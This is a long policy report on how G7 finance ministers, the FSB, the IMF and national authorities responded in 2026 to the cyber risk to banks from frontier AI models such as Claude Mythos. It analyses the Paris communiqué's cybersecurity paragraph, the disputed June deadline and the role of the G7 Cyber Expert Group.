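The FSB gave its strongest warning in August, in a letter to the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) discussed frontier AI alongside rising debt in financial markets. The FSB (2026) called the effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" about these models. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Euronews, 2026) quotes Bailey's view that frontier AI may be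 able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Bailey was particularly worried about finance's dependence on a small number of suppliers. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the letter told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

Bailey (2026) wrote to the G20 again on 12 October. The FSB's press release, reprinted by Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, lists AI, volatile government bonds and private credit among the risks to the financial system. The letter also introduced a finished set of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. These cover firms' own use of AI, so they apply only indirectly to attacks by outsiders who use it. The FSB's press releases on the two letters contain no estimate of how likely a systemic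 attack is or how much it would cost.

Just before the Paris meeting, the Bank of England, the British finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They judged the models' hacking abilities to be "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at lower cost, as Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The April tests support this judgement for building exploits, but not for attacks on well-defended banks.

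These warnings are less independent than they look. Bailey heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, and the IMF's staff paper draws on the FSB's work and on British tests of Mythos. The institutions agree on how an attack could spread, but none has published a probability.

### Why cyberattacks have not yet caused a financial crisis

In its April 2024 stability report, the IMF found that the number of cyberattacks had almost doubled since before the COVID-19 pandemic and that nearly a fifth of incidents affected financial firms. None of the incidents had become systemic, and most reported direct losses were around $0.5 million, which a bank can easily absorb. But the risk of an extreme loss of $2.5 billion or more had grown.

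One reason for this record is that an outage leaves a bank's assets intact, and its central bank can lend it money until its systems are running again. In 2008, by contrast, banks held loans and securities that had lost much of their value. Most attackers also want to get paid, so they have little reason to bring down the payment system. And until recently, a serious attack took scarce experts a long time, so attackers usually hit one firm or supplier at a time while the rest of the system kept working.

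AI mainly threatens the last of these protections, the scarcity of experts. If a model can do the experts' work, more groups can attack, and the same group can attack many firms before any of them installs the patch. The other protections don't depend on that scarcity. For example, a central bank can lend against sound assets whether a human or a model wrote the exploit, as long as its own systems work and it can trust the banks' records.

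In its October report, the IMF also allows that an attack might do only limited damage. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the IMF does not think the three risks it describes would necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves. The risks become systemic if existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing by investors, amplify them until banks and markets can no longer supply credit.

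The evidence is weaker for the later steps from software flaw to financial crisis. Attackers have clearly become faster, and CrowdStrike reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, although the company sells protection against them. Dozens of firms have also had simultaneous outages, through the credit unions' supplier and CrowdStrike's own update. But the attack on the credit unions and the failures of the settlement systems happened before Mythos existed, and they did not set off a general run on banks. A larger disruption caused by a frontier model, with frightened depositors and forced sales, is still hypothetical.

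Finding flaws faster matters only for attacks that use them. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of the intrusions CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software. The intruders moved through authorised routes, for example with a stolen password. AI can help with these intrusions too, by writing convincing messages that trick employees or imitating a manager's voice. Adrian and colleagues add that faked statements and news could increase panic in markets already under stress. A false message that a bank had failed would be more believable while its app was down.

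### How far the same models help defenders

The IMF's May article calls AI "a critical part of the solution". Banks already use AI tools to spot unusual behaviour on their networks, detect fraud and sort through security alerts that arrive faster than people can read them. Software makers can also use models to find flaws in a program before releasing it, so that attackers never get the chance to exploit them. An attack on a program is more dangerous when hundreds of banks use it, but a single repair then protects them all.

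Defenders have some lasting advantages. A bank has the code of its own programs and can let a model search it openly for weeks, while an outsider may have to guess how a closed system works. The bank can also restrict which parts of its network communicate. But an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the bank has failed to repair.

For now, fixing flaws seems to be slower than finding them. By late May, software maintainers had patched only a small part of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of greater operational risks for organisations that can't keep up with the faster pace of patching. But a bank that hurries and installs patches with less testing is more likely to cause an outage itself. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with an update to a security product.

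The mitigating factors that the IMF listed in May may not last either, and the IMF itself expected them to erode quickly. One was that advanced hacking abilities were not yet widely available, but the public could already use GPT-5.5, which had matched an early Mythos version in one of AISI's tests. Poorer countries could be affected first, since their banks rely on the same global software but have fewer security staff, and often depend on small suppliers that are slow to issue patches.

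Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the most important systems would withstand an attack. When a Daily Mail article described the Bank of England's defences as unsophisticated, Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, called the claim "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" and explained that the Bank does not discuss its defences in detail for security reasons. That policy is sensible, but it means the public has to rely on the Bank's own assurances.

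Even a bank that knows its weaknesses may spend too little on fixing them. In the invented example, most of the early trouble fell on banks that had never used the faulty program. The four that had would not have counted those costs when deciding how quickly to install the patch. Adrian and colleagues conclude from this gap between private and public costs that governments have to intervene.

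## How did Mythos reach the finance ministers' agenda?

The US Treasury warned the heads of some of America's largest banks about Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. France had presented its priorities for the G7 finance track on 3 February. Mythos therefore had to be added to an agenda that was already full and that the war with Iran had since disrupted.

### Bank chiefs at the US Treasury

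US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the bankers to the Treasury's headquarters at short notice. Many were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon could not attend, although his bank was one of the few financial firms that already had access to the model.

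Powell's presence mattered because the Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that same week an appeals court declined to suspend the label. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's participation signalled concern about the whole financial system, separate from the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

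Anthropic had briefed senior American officials on the model before releasing it, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, gave the government some credit for the restricted release, saying on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had said it restricted the release so that its partners could repair important software first.

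In June, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings from the banking industry about the Federal Reserve's payment systems had also helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

News of the Treasury meeting broke on 9 April. The next day, Canada's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives met to discuss cybersecurity, including Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank of England planned to discuss the model with financial firms within two weeks.

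Bailey spoke about Mythos at Columbia University in New York on 14 April. He said people had woken up, "I think it was last Friday", to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That Friday was three days after Anthropic's announcement, but only one day after the press reported the Treasury meeting. Bailey may have misremembered the date, or the Treasury meeting may have alarmed other central bankers more than the announcement had.

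### The Washington meetings in mid-April

Finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Mythos dominated their conversations instead, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Officials were particularly worried that the model could combine several vulnerabilities into one attack without human direction. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and Bessent's former chief of staff, expected the subject to be "absolutely essential on the international agenda for the next few months".

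The G7 finance ministers and governors held their own meeting in Washington on Wednesday 15 April. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, told Bloomberg that day that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts because they shared an interest in a resilient financial system. Two unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials at the meeting had discussed the need for an international institutional framework to govern AI. The next steps were unclear, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*.

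The official accounts of the meeting do not mention any of this. On 16 April the French Finance Ministry (2026) issued a press release listing three priorities the members had discussed: the economic and financial consequences of the Middle East crisis, supplies of critical minerals, and support for Ukraine. The release does not mention AI or cyber risk. It mentions Bailey, who attended one day after the Columbia speech, only in connection with the war's economic effects. Japan's Ministry of Finance lists the same three subjects. Katayama also met Bessent for 20 minutes on 15 April, and the ministry's summary, *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting* (2026), mentions oil and currency markets but not AI.

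The press reports and the official accounts can both be right. Mythos had been public for only eight days, and a press release about a meeting's main business can easily leave out a short exchange on something new. But the evidence that the G7 discussed an AI framework comes from two anonymous sources, and the members published nothing about it. The G7 probably talked about AI on 15 April without yet making it an item of business.

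Some regulators in Washington doubted that there would be any coordinated global response, given the tensions between governments. European supervisors were still gathering basic information, and most had not been able to test the model. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were preparing to question banks about their readiness, a source told Reuters, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the authority was still "contemplating what is the right answer" but was not starting from scratch. It had recently gained powers to supervise EU banks' main technology suppliers.

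### From Washington to Paris

Over the next four weeks, governments worked on the problem mostly alone or in pairs. In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which authorities and financial firms plan for disruptions, discussed the new models on 22 April. It announced afterwards that the sector was prepared for them, according to Reuters' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. The Bank of England co-chairs the group, though its governor, Bailey, had expressed alarm eight days earlier.

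Meanwhile Bailey, as chair of the FSB, asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed. The joint British statement on frontier AI followed on 15 May.

Japan's preparations led more directly to Paris. On 22 April Katayama told reporters that finance ministers had a responsibility to deal with threats to the banking system, and that the G7 was one of the places where they discussed such threats. According to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, Katayama also said that Kyriakos Pierrakakis, Greece's finance minister and chair of the Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers, had expressed strong concerns about Mythos in a recent conversation. Two days later Katayama met the heads of the Bank of Japan, the stock exchange and the country's three largest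 banks. They approved a plan for a joint working group, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026). Okasaka reported in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* that the group had 36 members, including the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI, and was due to first meet on 14 May.

Bessent visited Tokyo that week. He and Katayama had a two-hour dinner on 11 May and met again the next morning, and this time AI was on the agenda. Katayama said allies should respond together to AI-related cyber threats, and Bessent agreed. According to Katayama's account, published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, Bessent reported that the Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on "protocols" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Katayama didn't explain what the protocols covered, but expected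 the United States to share information from its work with the companies. They agreed to continue the discussion in Paris, which Katayama called their "next immediate opportunity".

Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that the US administration's early response to Mythos had set off a turf clash, and that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The article, published three days after the Paris meeting, suggests that the United States had not settled its own policy when it explained its approach to the other G7 members.

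### What each of them was worried about

Bailey was most concerned about how little anyone knew. In remarks quoted by City AM's *Bank of England*, he asked how far the new model could identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could exploit. He did not expect a permanent solution, because the cyber threat "never goes away" and officials can only keep reducing it. He was also unsure when to regulate. He told reporters in Washington that regulating too early might miss the target and distort the technology's development, but waiting too long might leave things "out of control".

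Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, worried mainly about the lack of rules. She called Anthropic a responsible company but warned that its model could be "really bad" in the wrong hands. She told Bloomberg Television that everybody wanted a framework to operate in, but that none existed and "we need to work on that". Her remarks imply that Anthropic's caution was not enough, because the next company to build such a model might be less careful.

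Bessent put more weight on American leadership. In an interview on 3 May, he called Mythos a "step change" in the power of one model and expected other companies to match it. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* reports that he answered "You should" when the interviewer asked whether Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts. But he said it was important that the United States "stays ahead", and asked viewers to imagine China or a non-state group with the lead. He spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and of AI companies that were already working with the government, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. He also played down the April meeting with the bank chiefs as "less dramatic" than it had seemed. Lagarde's framework might have put international limits on companies whose lead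 Bessent wanted to protect.

Katayama shared Bessent's concern about China, which she thought could catch up within six months or a year. She wanted Western partners to coordinate closely before then and to keep countries outside that group from using the technology as a weapon. For Japan, coordination also meant access to the models. Bessent told her on 12 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would receive access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, had argued in April that all relevant institutions should have access, as reported in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

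The French hosts set more modest aims. In its press kit for the Paris meeting, the finance ministry wrote that France wanted to improve members' shared understanding of cyber threats and provide a framework for coordinating responses to cyber incidents in finance. France would build on the work of earlier G7 presidencies by studying how AI affects cybersecurity, particularly the newest models that can find many vulnerabilities. In his foreword, French central bank governor Villeroy de Galhau wrote of supporting innovation "without generating new risks, especially cyber-related risks".

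All of them agreed that the threat was serious, but they differed mainly over the remedy. A framework like the one Lagarde wanted might have required new rules for AI companies, which would almost certainly have needed American consent. The wider access Katayama wanted depended on Washington and the companies. France's plan for officials to study the threat and coordinate their responses was the easiest for every member to accept, because it required nothing from the companies and extended work the G7 was already doing.

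### AI in the plans for Paris

The May press kit gives AI much more attention than the April press release did. It has a section on AI and cybersecurity, and it names three priorities for the G7's work on financial stability: cyber crisis management, the risks of the latest frontier AI models, and extreme weather. It calls cyber risk the financial sector's "number one operational risk" (operational risk is the risk of losses from failed systems, human error, and outside events). Its reasons include finance's growing dependence on outside technology suppliers, the increase in cyberattacks in 2025, and the danger that hostile states will target banks.

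The contrast is partly due to length, since a press kit of more than 20 pages has room for subjects that a short press release leaves out. AI also gained prominence only within the chapter on financial stability. The kit's five priorities for the whole finance track cover economic security, global imbalances, critical minerals, Ukraine and developing countries, and do not mention AI or cyber risk. The French Finance Ministry's *France's G7 Presidency* (2026), a press release for the opening day, also leaves AI out of its three major priorities. It lists "cybersecurity challenges" under current affairs, after Ukraine and the Middle East. The French plans for AI were also vaguer than those for private credit, where Villeroy could point to technical workshops and a report on best practice in stress tests.

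AI shared a 90-minute session with financial stability and extreme weather on Monday 18 May. The session's title referred to "new technologies" but did not name AI. An equal split would have given each subject 30 minutes, the same as the separate session on illicit financial flows. Global imbalances had 160 minutes across Monday's working lunch and a session on Tuesday morning. None of Tuesday's sessions was about technology.

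Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris* (2026) was more specific than the programme, reporting on the opening day that the ministers would consider how to respond if criminals used models such as Claude Mythos to attack financial institutions.

Katayama's account of that Monday, published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, shows how much the discussion depended on the United States. She said that the issue originated in "developments by U.S. companies" and that the American delegation had explained it in great detail. She asked for a united G7 response to any attack, with the details decided by the Evian summit. Some participants also mentioned the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, as a setting for cooperation. Four G7 countries, including Japan and France, are not members.

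## What did the ministers agree in Paris?

The finance ministers and central bank governors included one sentence on frontier AI and cybersecurity in their Paris communiqué. In it, they announced that the G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) is doing extra work to map the risks and opportunities and, "where appropriate", to share information and identify best practices. The sentence sets no deadline, and the evidence that the ministers agreed on a June deadline is weaker than some press reports suggest.

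### Two texts with the same title

The two communiqués dated 19 May have the same title but different opening lines. The members' own text records a meeting on 18 May. The other records a meeting on 19 May that included consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. This second text has only nine paragraphs, four on the state of the world economy and five on trade imbalances.

The four partner countries are not parties to either text. The G7 describes the second text as reflecting a discussion among its members, "benefitting from exchanges" with the partners, who "welcomed the discussion". The partners therefore made no commitments on cyber risk or AI, although their banks rely on much of the same software as G7 banks.

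Agence Europe's *Financial stability, support for Ukraine, artificial intelligence and critical minerals* reported before the meeting that the organisers planned two statements, because France had invited the partners to a second round of talks on the Tuesday about the world economy and development aid.

Some of the closing coverage left out the AI passage. AFP's *France says G7 finance talks 'frank, sometimes difficult'* (2026) quotes only from the text on the world economy, which it calls the final communiqué, and does not mention AI. Agence Europe's *G7 Finance Ministers pledge to work together to address economic impact* links to both texts but describes the members' communiqué as being about Ukraine, supply chains and partnerships. Agence Europe had put AI in the headline of its preview, but five days of news about oil and bonds evidently led it to drop the subject from its summary.

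The French version of the members' communiqué, the G7's *Communiqué des ministres des Finances et des gouverneurs des banques centrales* (2026), carries a notice that only the English version is authoritative.

### The cybersecurity paragraph, clause by clause

Paragraph 21 covers cybersecurity and is the first of four under the heading "Emergence of new technologies in the financial sector". Only the last of its five sentences is about AI.

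In the first sentence, the ministers and governors say they are "committed to take actions" to strengthen their shared ability to respond to cyber incidents and to make the financial sector better prepared. This is the only commitment in the paragraph that they make in their own name. They don't specify any future actions. Their one example, in the second sentence, is a cross-border coordination exercise that simulated a large cyberattack affecting the financial systems of all G7 members. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) had already completed it on 18 May, the first day of the ministers' meeting, according to Banque de France's *Le groupe d'experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026).

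The third sentence is about quantum computers, which could one day break some of the encryption that protects payments and bank records. The CEG is working on this risk with a separate G7 group on quantum technologies. In the next paragraph, the ministers welcome a published report on how financial firms can prepare for quantum technologies. They had no comparable document on frontier AI to welcome, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only six weeks earlier.

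According to the fourth sentence, the CEG will work on cyber incident management, "broader threat assessments" and "other cyber-related priorities". These phrases are broad enough to cover almost anything the group might want to do, including work on attacks by people who use AI, so the CEG could probably have studied Mythos under this sentence alone.

The G7 responded to the new models in the fifth sentence, where it announced that the CEG "is undertaking additional efforts" on AI. The present tense means the work had already begun, so the ministers were endorsing it more than ordering it.

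"Additional" means that the CEG will do more than before, but not how much more. The sentence refers to "past work" without describing it. Either one more meeting a year or a permanent team would count as an additional effort. The communiqué doesn't mention any staff, meetings or final product by which anyone could later judge whether the effort had been large enough.

The first task is to "map" the cybersecurity risks and opportunities related to AI. Mapping means identifying the dangers, whom they affect and how they are connected, but not reducing them. The opportunities include defensive uses of AI.

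The other two tasks, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", come after the words "where appropriate". The wording requires the CEG to do the mapping, but makes these two tasks depend on someone judging them appropriate. The ministers don't say who. There are good reasons for caution about sharing. A leaked list of unpatched flaws in banking software would be very useful to an attacker, and some of what governments know about the models comes from companies or intelligence agencies that may not want it passed on. But the wording would also let a member withhold information simply because it preferred to.

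The ministers also use "where appropriate" elsewhere in the communiqué, for example about consulting outside experts on critical minerals and sharing data on investment funds and other non-banks. The phrase is a standard way to let every member accept a sentence without promising to act on it in every case, so its use here isn't evidence of a particular quarrel over AI.

The ministers also don't say who should share information with whom. Katayama's summary on the Tuesday mentions exchange "among G7 experts", which suggests that officials would share information with one another. The sentence contains no promise that banks will hear about newly discovered flaws any sooner. Agreeing to "identify" best practices is also a weaker commitment than agreeing to adopt them.

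The sentence is worded so broadly that the result depends on what the CEG and the governments behind it choose to do. The CEG could do everything it strictly requires by writing a ten-page confidential survey of how attackers and defenders can use AI, then deciding that nothing in it was suitable for sharing. The sentence would also cover a much more ambitious programme, in which authorities warned one another about serious flaws within hours and published a joint guide to emergency patching.

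### The AI paragraph and its dashboard

Paragraph 24 deals separately with AI in finance and the wider economy, and does not mention cyberattacks. The ministers welcome continuing discussion of AI in finance among experts from central banks, finance ministries, supervisors and global financial institutions. They also thank their own institutions for monitoring how AI is spreading through businesses and how firms expect it to change productivity and employment.

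The AI paragraph in the Paris communiqué is close to what the finance track agreed a year earlier in Banff, Canada. There, the G7 discussed productivity, acknowledged AI's benefits for finance and noted the need to monitor risks to financial stability as more firms adopted the technology. Both paragraphs are mainly about what happens when banks and other businesses use AI themselves. The sentence in paragraph 21 adds the danger of attackers using AI, which a bank faces even if it uses none itself.

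According to the AI paragraph, a G7 "AI dashboard" was "scheduled to be updated and published in November", possibly with results from business surveys that a working group of central banks was conducting. By early December there was no sign of the updated dashboard. The G7 may have missed the date, or it may have published the update on an official website without attracting attention.

Outsiders could infer little about the cybersecurity work from a delay to the dashboard. The surveys cover businesses' use of AI, so the dashboard would help economists track how quickly the technology is spreading, but it probably wouldn't help a security team decide which program to patch. Still, the dashboard promise is more precise than the one about frontier AI, because it includes a month and a public result. Outsiders can check whether the dashboard exists, but they may never find out whether the CEG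 has finished its map, since the ministers did not promise to publish it.

### What the communiqué leaves out

Neither paragraph names Mythos, Anthropic or any other model or company. The whole document is similarly cautious. In the passage on critical minerals, for example, the ministers object to "arbitrary export restrictions by third countries" without naming China, which Jiji Press reported they apparently had in mind. The general term "frontier AI models" is also practical because it covers Mythos and the OpenAI and Google models that Katayama mentioned, and will cover their successors.

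The text also gives no estimate of how capable the models are or how much danger they pose to banks, and its only description is "recent developments". Katayama was more specific with reporters on the Monday. She said American firms had models able to detect vulnerabilities "with a probability exceeding 70 percent", but did not say where the figure came from. It may be a garbled version of a result from Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts. That test measured how often the model could exploit known flaws rather than detect new ones.

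The sentence on frontier AI gives the CEG no deadline and no occasion on which it must report back, although the ministers set dates for other work in the same document. They planned an event on financing critical minerals for 10 June and a workshop on private credit for the second half of the year, and they expected an OECD report on taxing the digital economy by the end of 2026.

The ministers also offered no money, either for the CEG's survey or for the people who have to fix the flaws. The CEG may not need any to write a survey, since governments already pay its officials. Money could make more of a difference to fixing flaws, because some open-source maintainers were already overloaded. The ministers did mention sums for other purposes, including at least €500 million for repairs to the shelter over the destroyed Chornobyl reactor.

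A communiqué cannot impose duties on AI companies, but the ministers could have asked them to warn banks before releasing a powerful model, or to let supervisors test it. They make a similar request in the section on critical minerals, where they call on the multilateral development banks, which are also outside the finance ministries, to speed up their programmes. An appeal to AI developers would have placed no legal obligation on the ministers, but it might have been difficult for the United States, whose Treasury was negotiating its own arrangements with the companies.

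The communiqué also doesn't mention access to the models, even though Katayama had argued for it in the discussion. She told reporters that after the American delegation's explanation, no country had expressed "a particularly negative view regarding access", and that many participants seemed to think things were moving in that direction. If her account is right, the members were fairly close to agreeing that more countries should have access. Deciding which countries, on what terms and at whose risk is much harder, and Katayama expected access to become "a very significant issue".

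### Where the June deadline came from

Katayama, Japan's minister for finance and financial services, spoke to reporters in Paris on the evenings of 18 and 19 May. The G7 issued its communiqué between the two press conferences. The record of both press conferences consists of excerpts in provisional English translation from Japan's Financial Services Agency.

| | Katayama, 18 May | Communiqué, 19 May | Katayama, 19 May |
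|---|---|---|---|
| Work by experts | Monitor cyber risks closely | Map risks and opportunities related to AI | No separate mention |
| Sharing | Share countermeasures promptly among members | Share information "where appropriate" | Strengthen exchange among G7 experts |
| Next step | Develop further concrete measures | Identify best practices "where appropriate" | Advance efforts to identify best practices |
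| Timing | "toward the Summit in Evian" | None | None |
| Models named | Mythos, a coming OpenAI model, a version of Gemini | None | Mythos |

On the Monday evening, Katayama proposed that the G7 settle on a united response to attacks by the time the leaders met at the summit. She also described what the group had agreed, in softer terms. According to Japan's Financial Services Agency, she said that the members would "develop further concrete measures toward the Summit". The English wording could mean that the measures had to be finished by the summit, or simply that the work was preparation for it.

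Her answers to questions favour the softer meaning. She expected the discussions to become "considerably more concrete" by the summit, and said that cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would work intensively on measures over the coming month. She also said it would be interesting to see how much of this the leaders could put in their declaration. She would probably not have left that so open if she believed the G7 had firmly promised results by mid-June. When a reporter asked which specific actions the G7 could take, she named none, explaining that the lunch discussion had been confidential.

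Jiji Press, which carried the story to readers outside Japan, first reported on 18 May that the officials had agreed to "draw up concrete measures" against AI-assisted attacks. It reported no agreed date for the measures, but said Katayama had told the officials that they should reach a decision by June.

Jiji's reports the next day did not keep this distinction. One reported, without naming a source, that the G7 "will come up with specific countermeasures" in the run-up to the summit. That statement directly followed a quotation from the communiqué, so a reader could easily assume that the communiqué also gave the date. Another, Jiji Press' *G7 Worried over Middle East Crisis Impact on Growth, Inflation* (2026), reported that the officials had "agreed to compile countermeasures" before the summit. It added that they had Claude Mythos in mind, which is also the reporter's explanation and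 not the ministers' wording.

All three reports come from one agency, Jiji, whose reporters were covering the Japanese delegation, so they don't independently confirm one another. The only person they quote on AI is Katayama. Jiji may have had other sources in Paris, but it doesn't cite any for the June date.

By Tuesday evening, Katayama's account had moved closer to the communiqué. In the part of the press conference that Japan's Financial Services Agency published, she repeated the communiqué's points about information and best practices almost word for word, and also named Mythos. She gave no date for them. She said "a number of issues" needed more work before Evian, but then talked about critical minerals. She may have returned to the AI measures in a part the agency left out.

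The hosts' public statements do little to clarify whether the ministers set a firm June deadline. In the press kit's foreword, Lescure listed cyber risks among the challenges that required joint solutions. He also wrote that the ministers needed to "drive this momentum through to the Evian Summit", referring to the finance track's work in general. At the close of the meeting, the press reported his remarks on the Strait of Hormuz, trade imbalances and the value of dialogue, but none on AI or cyberattacks. Agence Europe also quotes Champagne on the war and Dombrovskis on sanctions against Russia. Champagne had said in April that he wanted to discuss Mythos with his G7 counterparts, so he might have mentioned a firm June deadline if there had been one. But reporters may not have asked him about it, or may not have used his answer.

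Katayama is a good source for what happened in the room, because she took part in the discussion and described it the same evening in remarks published by her ministry's sister agency. But she had pushed for a decision by June, which gave her a reason to present the outcome as close to what she had asked for. The ministers probably talked about having measures ready for Evian, and nobody objected strongly, but the evidence does not show that all the members accepted a deadline.

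The gap between her Monday account and the communiqué has two plausible explanations. Officials usually negotiate most of such a text in advance, so the paragraph may have been nearly finished before the ministers' lunch. Alternatively, some members may have been willing to aim for June but not to put it in writing. Lescure had warned on 13 May that the group did not agree on everything, "first and foremost with our American friends", though he was not speaking about AI in particular. The communiqué is dated Tuesday, so the members had at least a night to add a mention of the summit if they all wanted one.

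The sources support at most an informal target, which one minister, Katayama, reported and one news agency, Jiji, then presented as a plan. Neither said what a "concrete measure" would be. It could have meant a shared list of emergency contacts or a common rule on how quickly banks must install patches. At Evian four weeks later, the G7 leaders promised to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

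## What is the G7 Cyber Expert Group, and what can it do?

The Paris communiqué left the work on frontier AI and cybersecurity to the G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG), a standing group of officials from the finance track. The CEG gives advice and helps authorities coordinate, but it cannot make a bank install a patch or an AI company share a model. Some of its members work for supervisors that can give banks orders, so its influence depends largely on how those supervisors use its advice in their own countries.

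### Members and chairs

The G7 set up the CEG in 2015, under Germany's presidency, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*. Its members come from the G7 countries' central banks, finance ministries and financial supervisors, and the EU also takes part. Germany, for example, sends officials from the Bundesbank (its central bank), the finance ministry and the financial regulator BaFin. The group usually meets five times a year, talks regularly with the financial industry, and reports to the finance ministers and central bank governors.

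The Bank of England and the US Treasury have co-chaired the group from the beginning and run its secretariat, whichever country holds the G7 presidency. *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*, a US Treasury press release on one of the group's 2025 papers, lists the co-chairs as Cory Wilson, a Treasury official responsible for cybersecurity, and Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's executive director for supervisory risk.

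This arrangement could help with frontier AI. In May the Treasury was working on "protocols" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. The two governments probably knew more about the models than most other members, though how much they told the group isn't public.

The CEG now has a permanent mandate, so its AI work doesn't have to end with the French presidency. The mandate apparently wasn't permanent in November 2021, when Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, endorsed a renewal (U.S. Treasury, *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Virtual Meeting*, 2021). The U.S. Treasury (2026) has said it looks forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group as the United States prepares to take over the G7.

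### Ten years of advice

The group is best known for its "Fundamental Elements", a series of short papers on good practice. The first appeared in October 2016 and contained eight broad principles of cybersecurity, according to Defense Daily's *G7 Issues Fundamental Elements Of Cyber Security For Financial Sector*. Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes collection of Fundamental Elements documents* (2023) lists two more from October 2018, one on suppliers and one on threat-led penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a firm using the methods of real attackers. In October 2022 the group added a paper on ransomware and addressed suppliers again. The U.S. Treasury describes the series as "non-prescriptive and non-binding".

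More recent papers deal with narrower problems. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, which the British government published in July 2025, covers reconnecting to a firm after a cyberattack. When an intruder breaks into a bank, other firms may disconnect from it to protect themselves. Reconnecting too early may let the intruder reach them too, but waiting too long keeps payments blocked and worsens the shortage of cash.

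The framework divides reconnection into phases. The bank finds out how the attacker got in and what the attack affected, repairs its systems, and gives its partners evidence that the systems are safe. This evidence can include a signed statement from the person responsible for security, backed by an outside investigator. The partners then reconnect gradually, starting with test transactions, before resuming normal business. Each partner still makes its own decision about reconnecting, but the framework gives them a common vocabulary and a list of things to ask for, which could save hours of argument during a crisis.

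In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap for replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break. It has six phases, beginning with making executives aware of the problem and listing everywhere a firm uses encryption. The group suggested 2035 as an overall target and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems, but called this time range "non-authoritative".

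### The September 2025 statement on AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued a five-page statement on AI and cybersecurity seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The statement is probably the main "past work" that the ministers had in mind in Paris.

The group said AI can help defenders by noticing odd behaviour on a network, detecting fraud and deepfakes, summarising incidents for security staff and monitoring suppliers. AI can also find software vulnerabilities and help a firm decide which to patch first.

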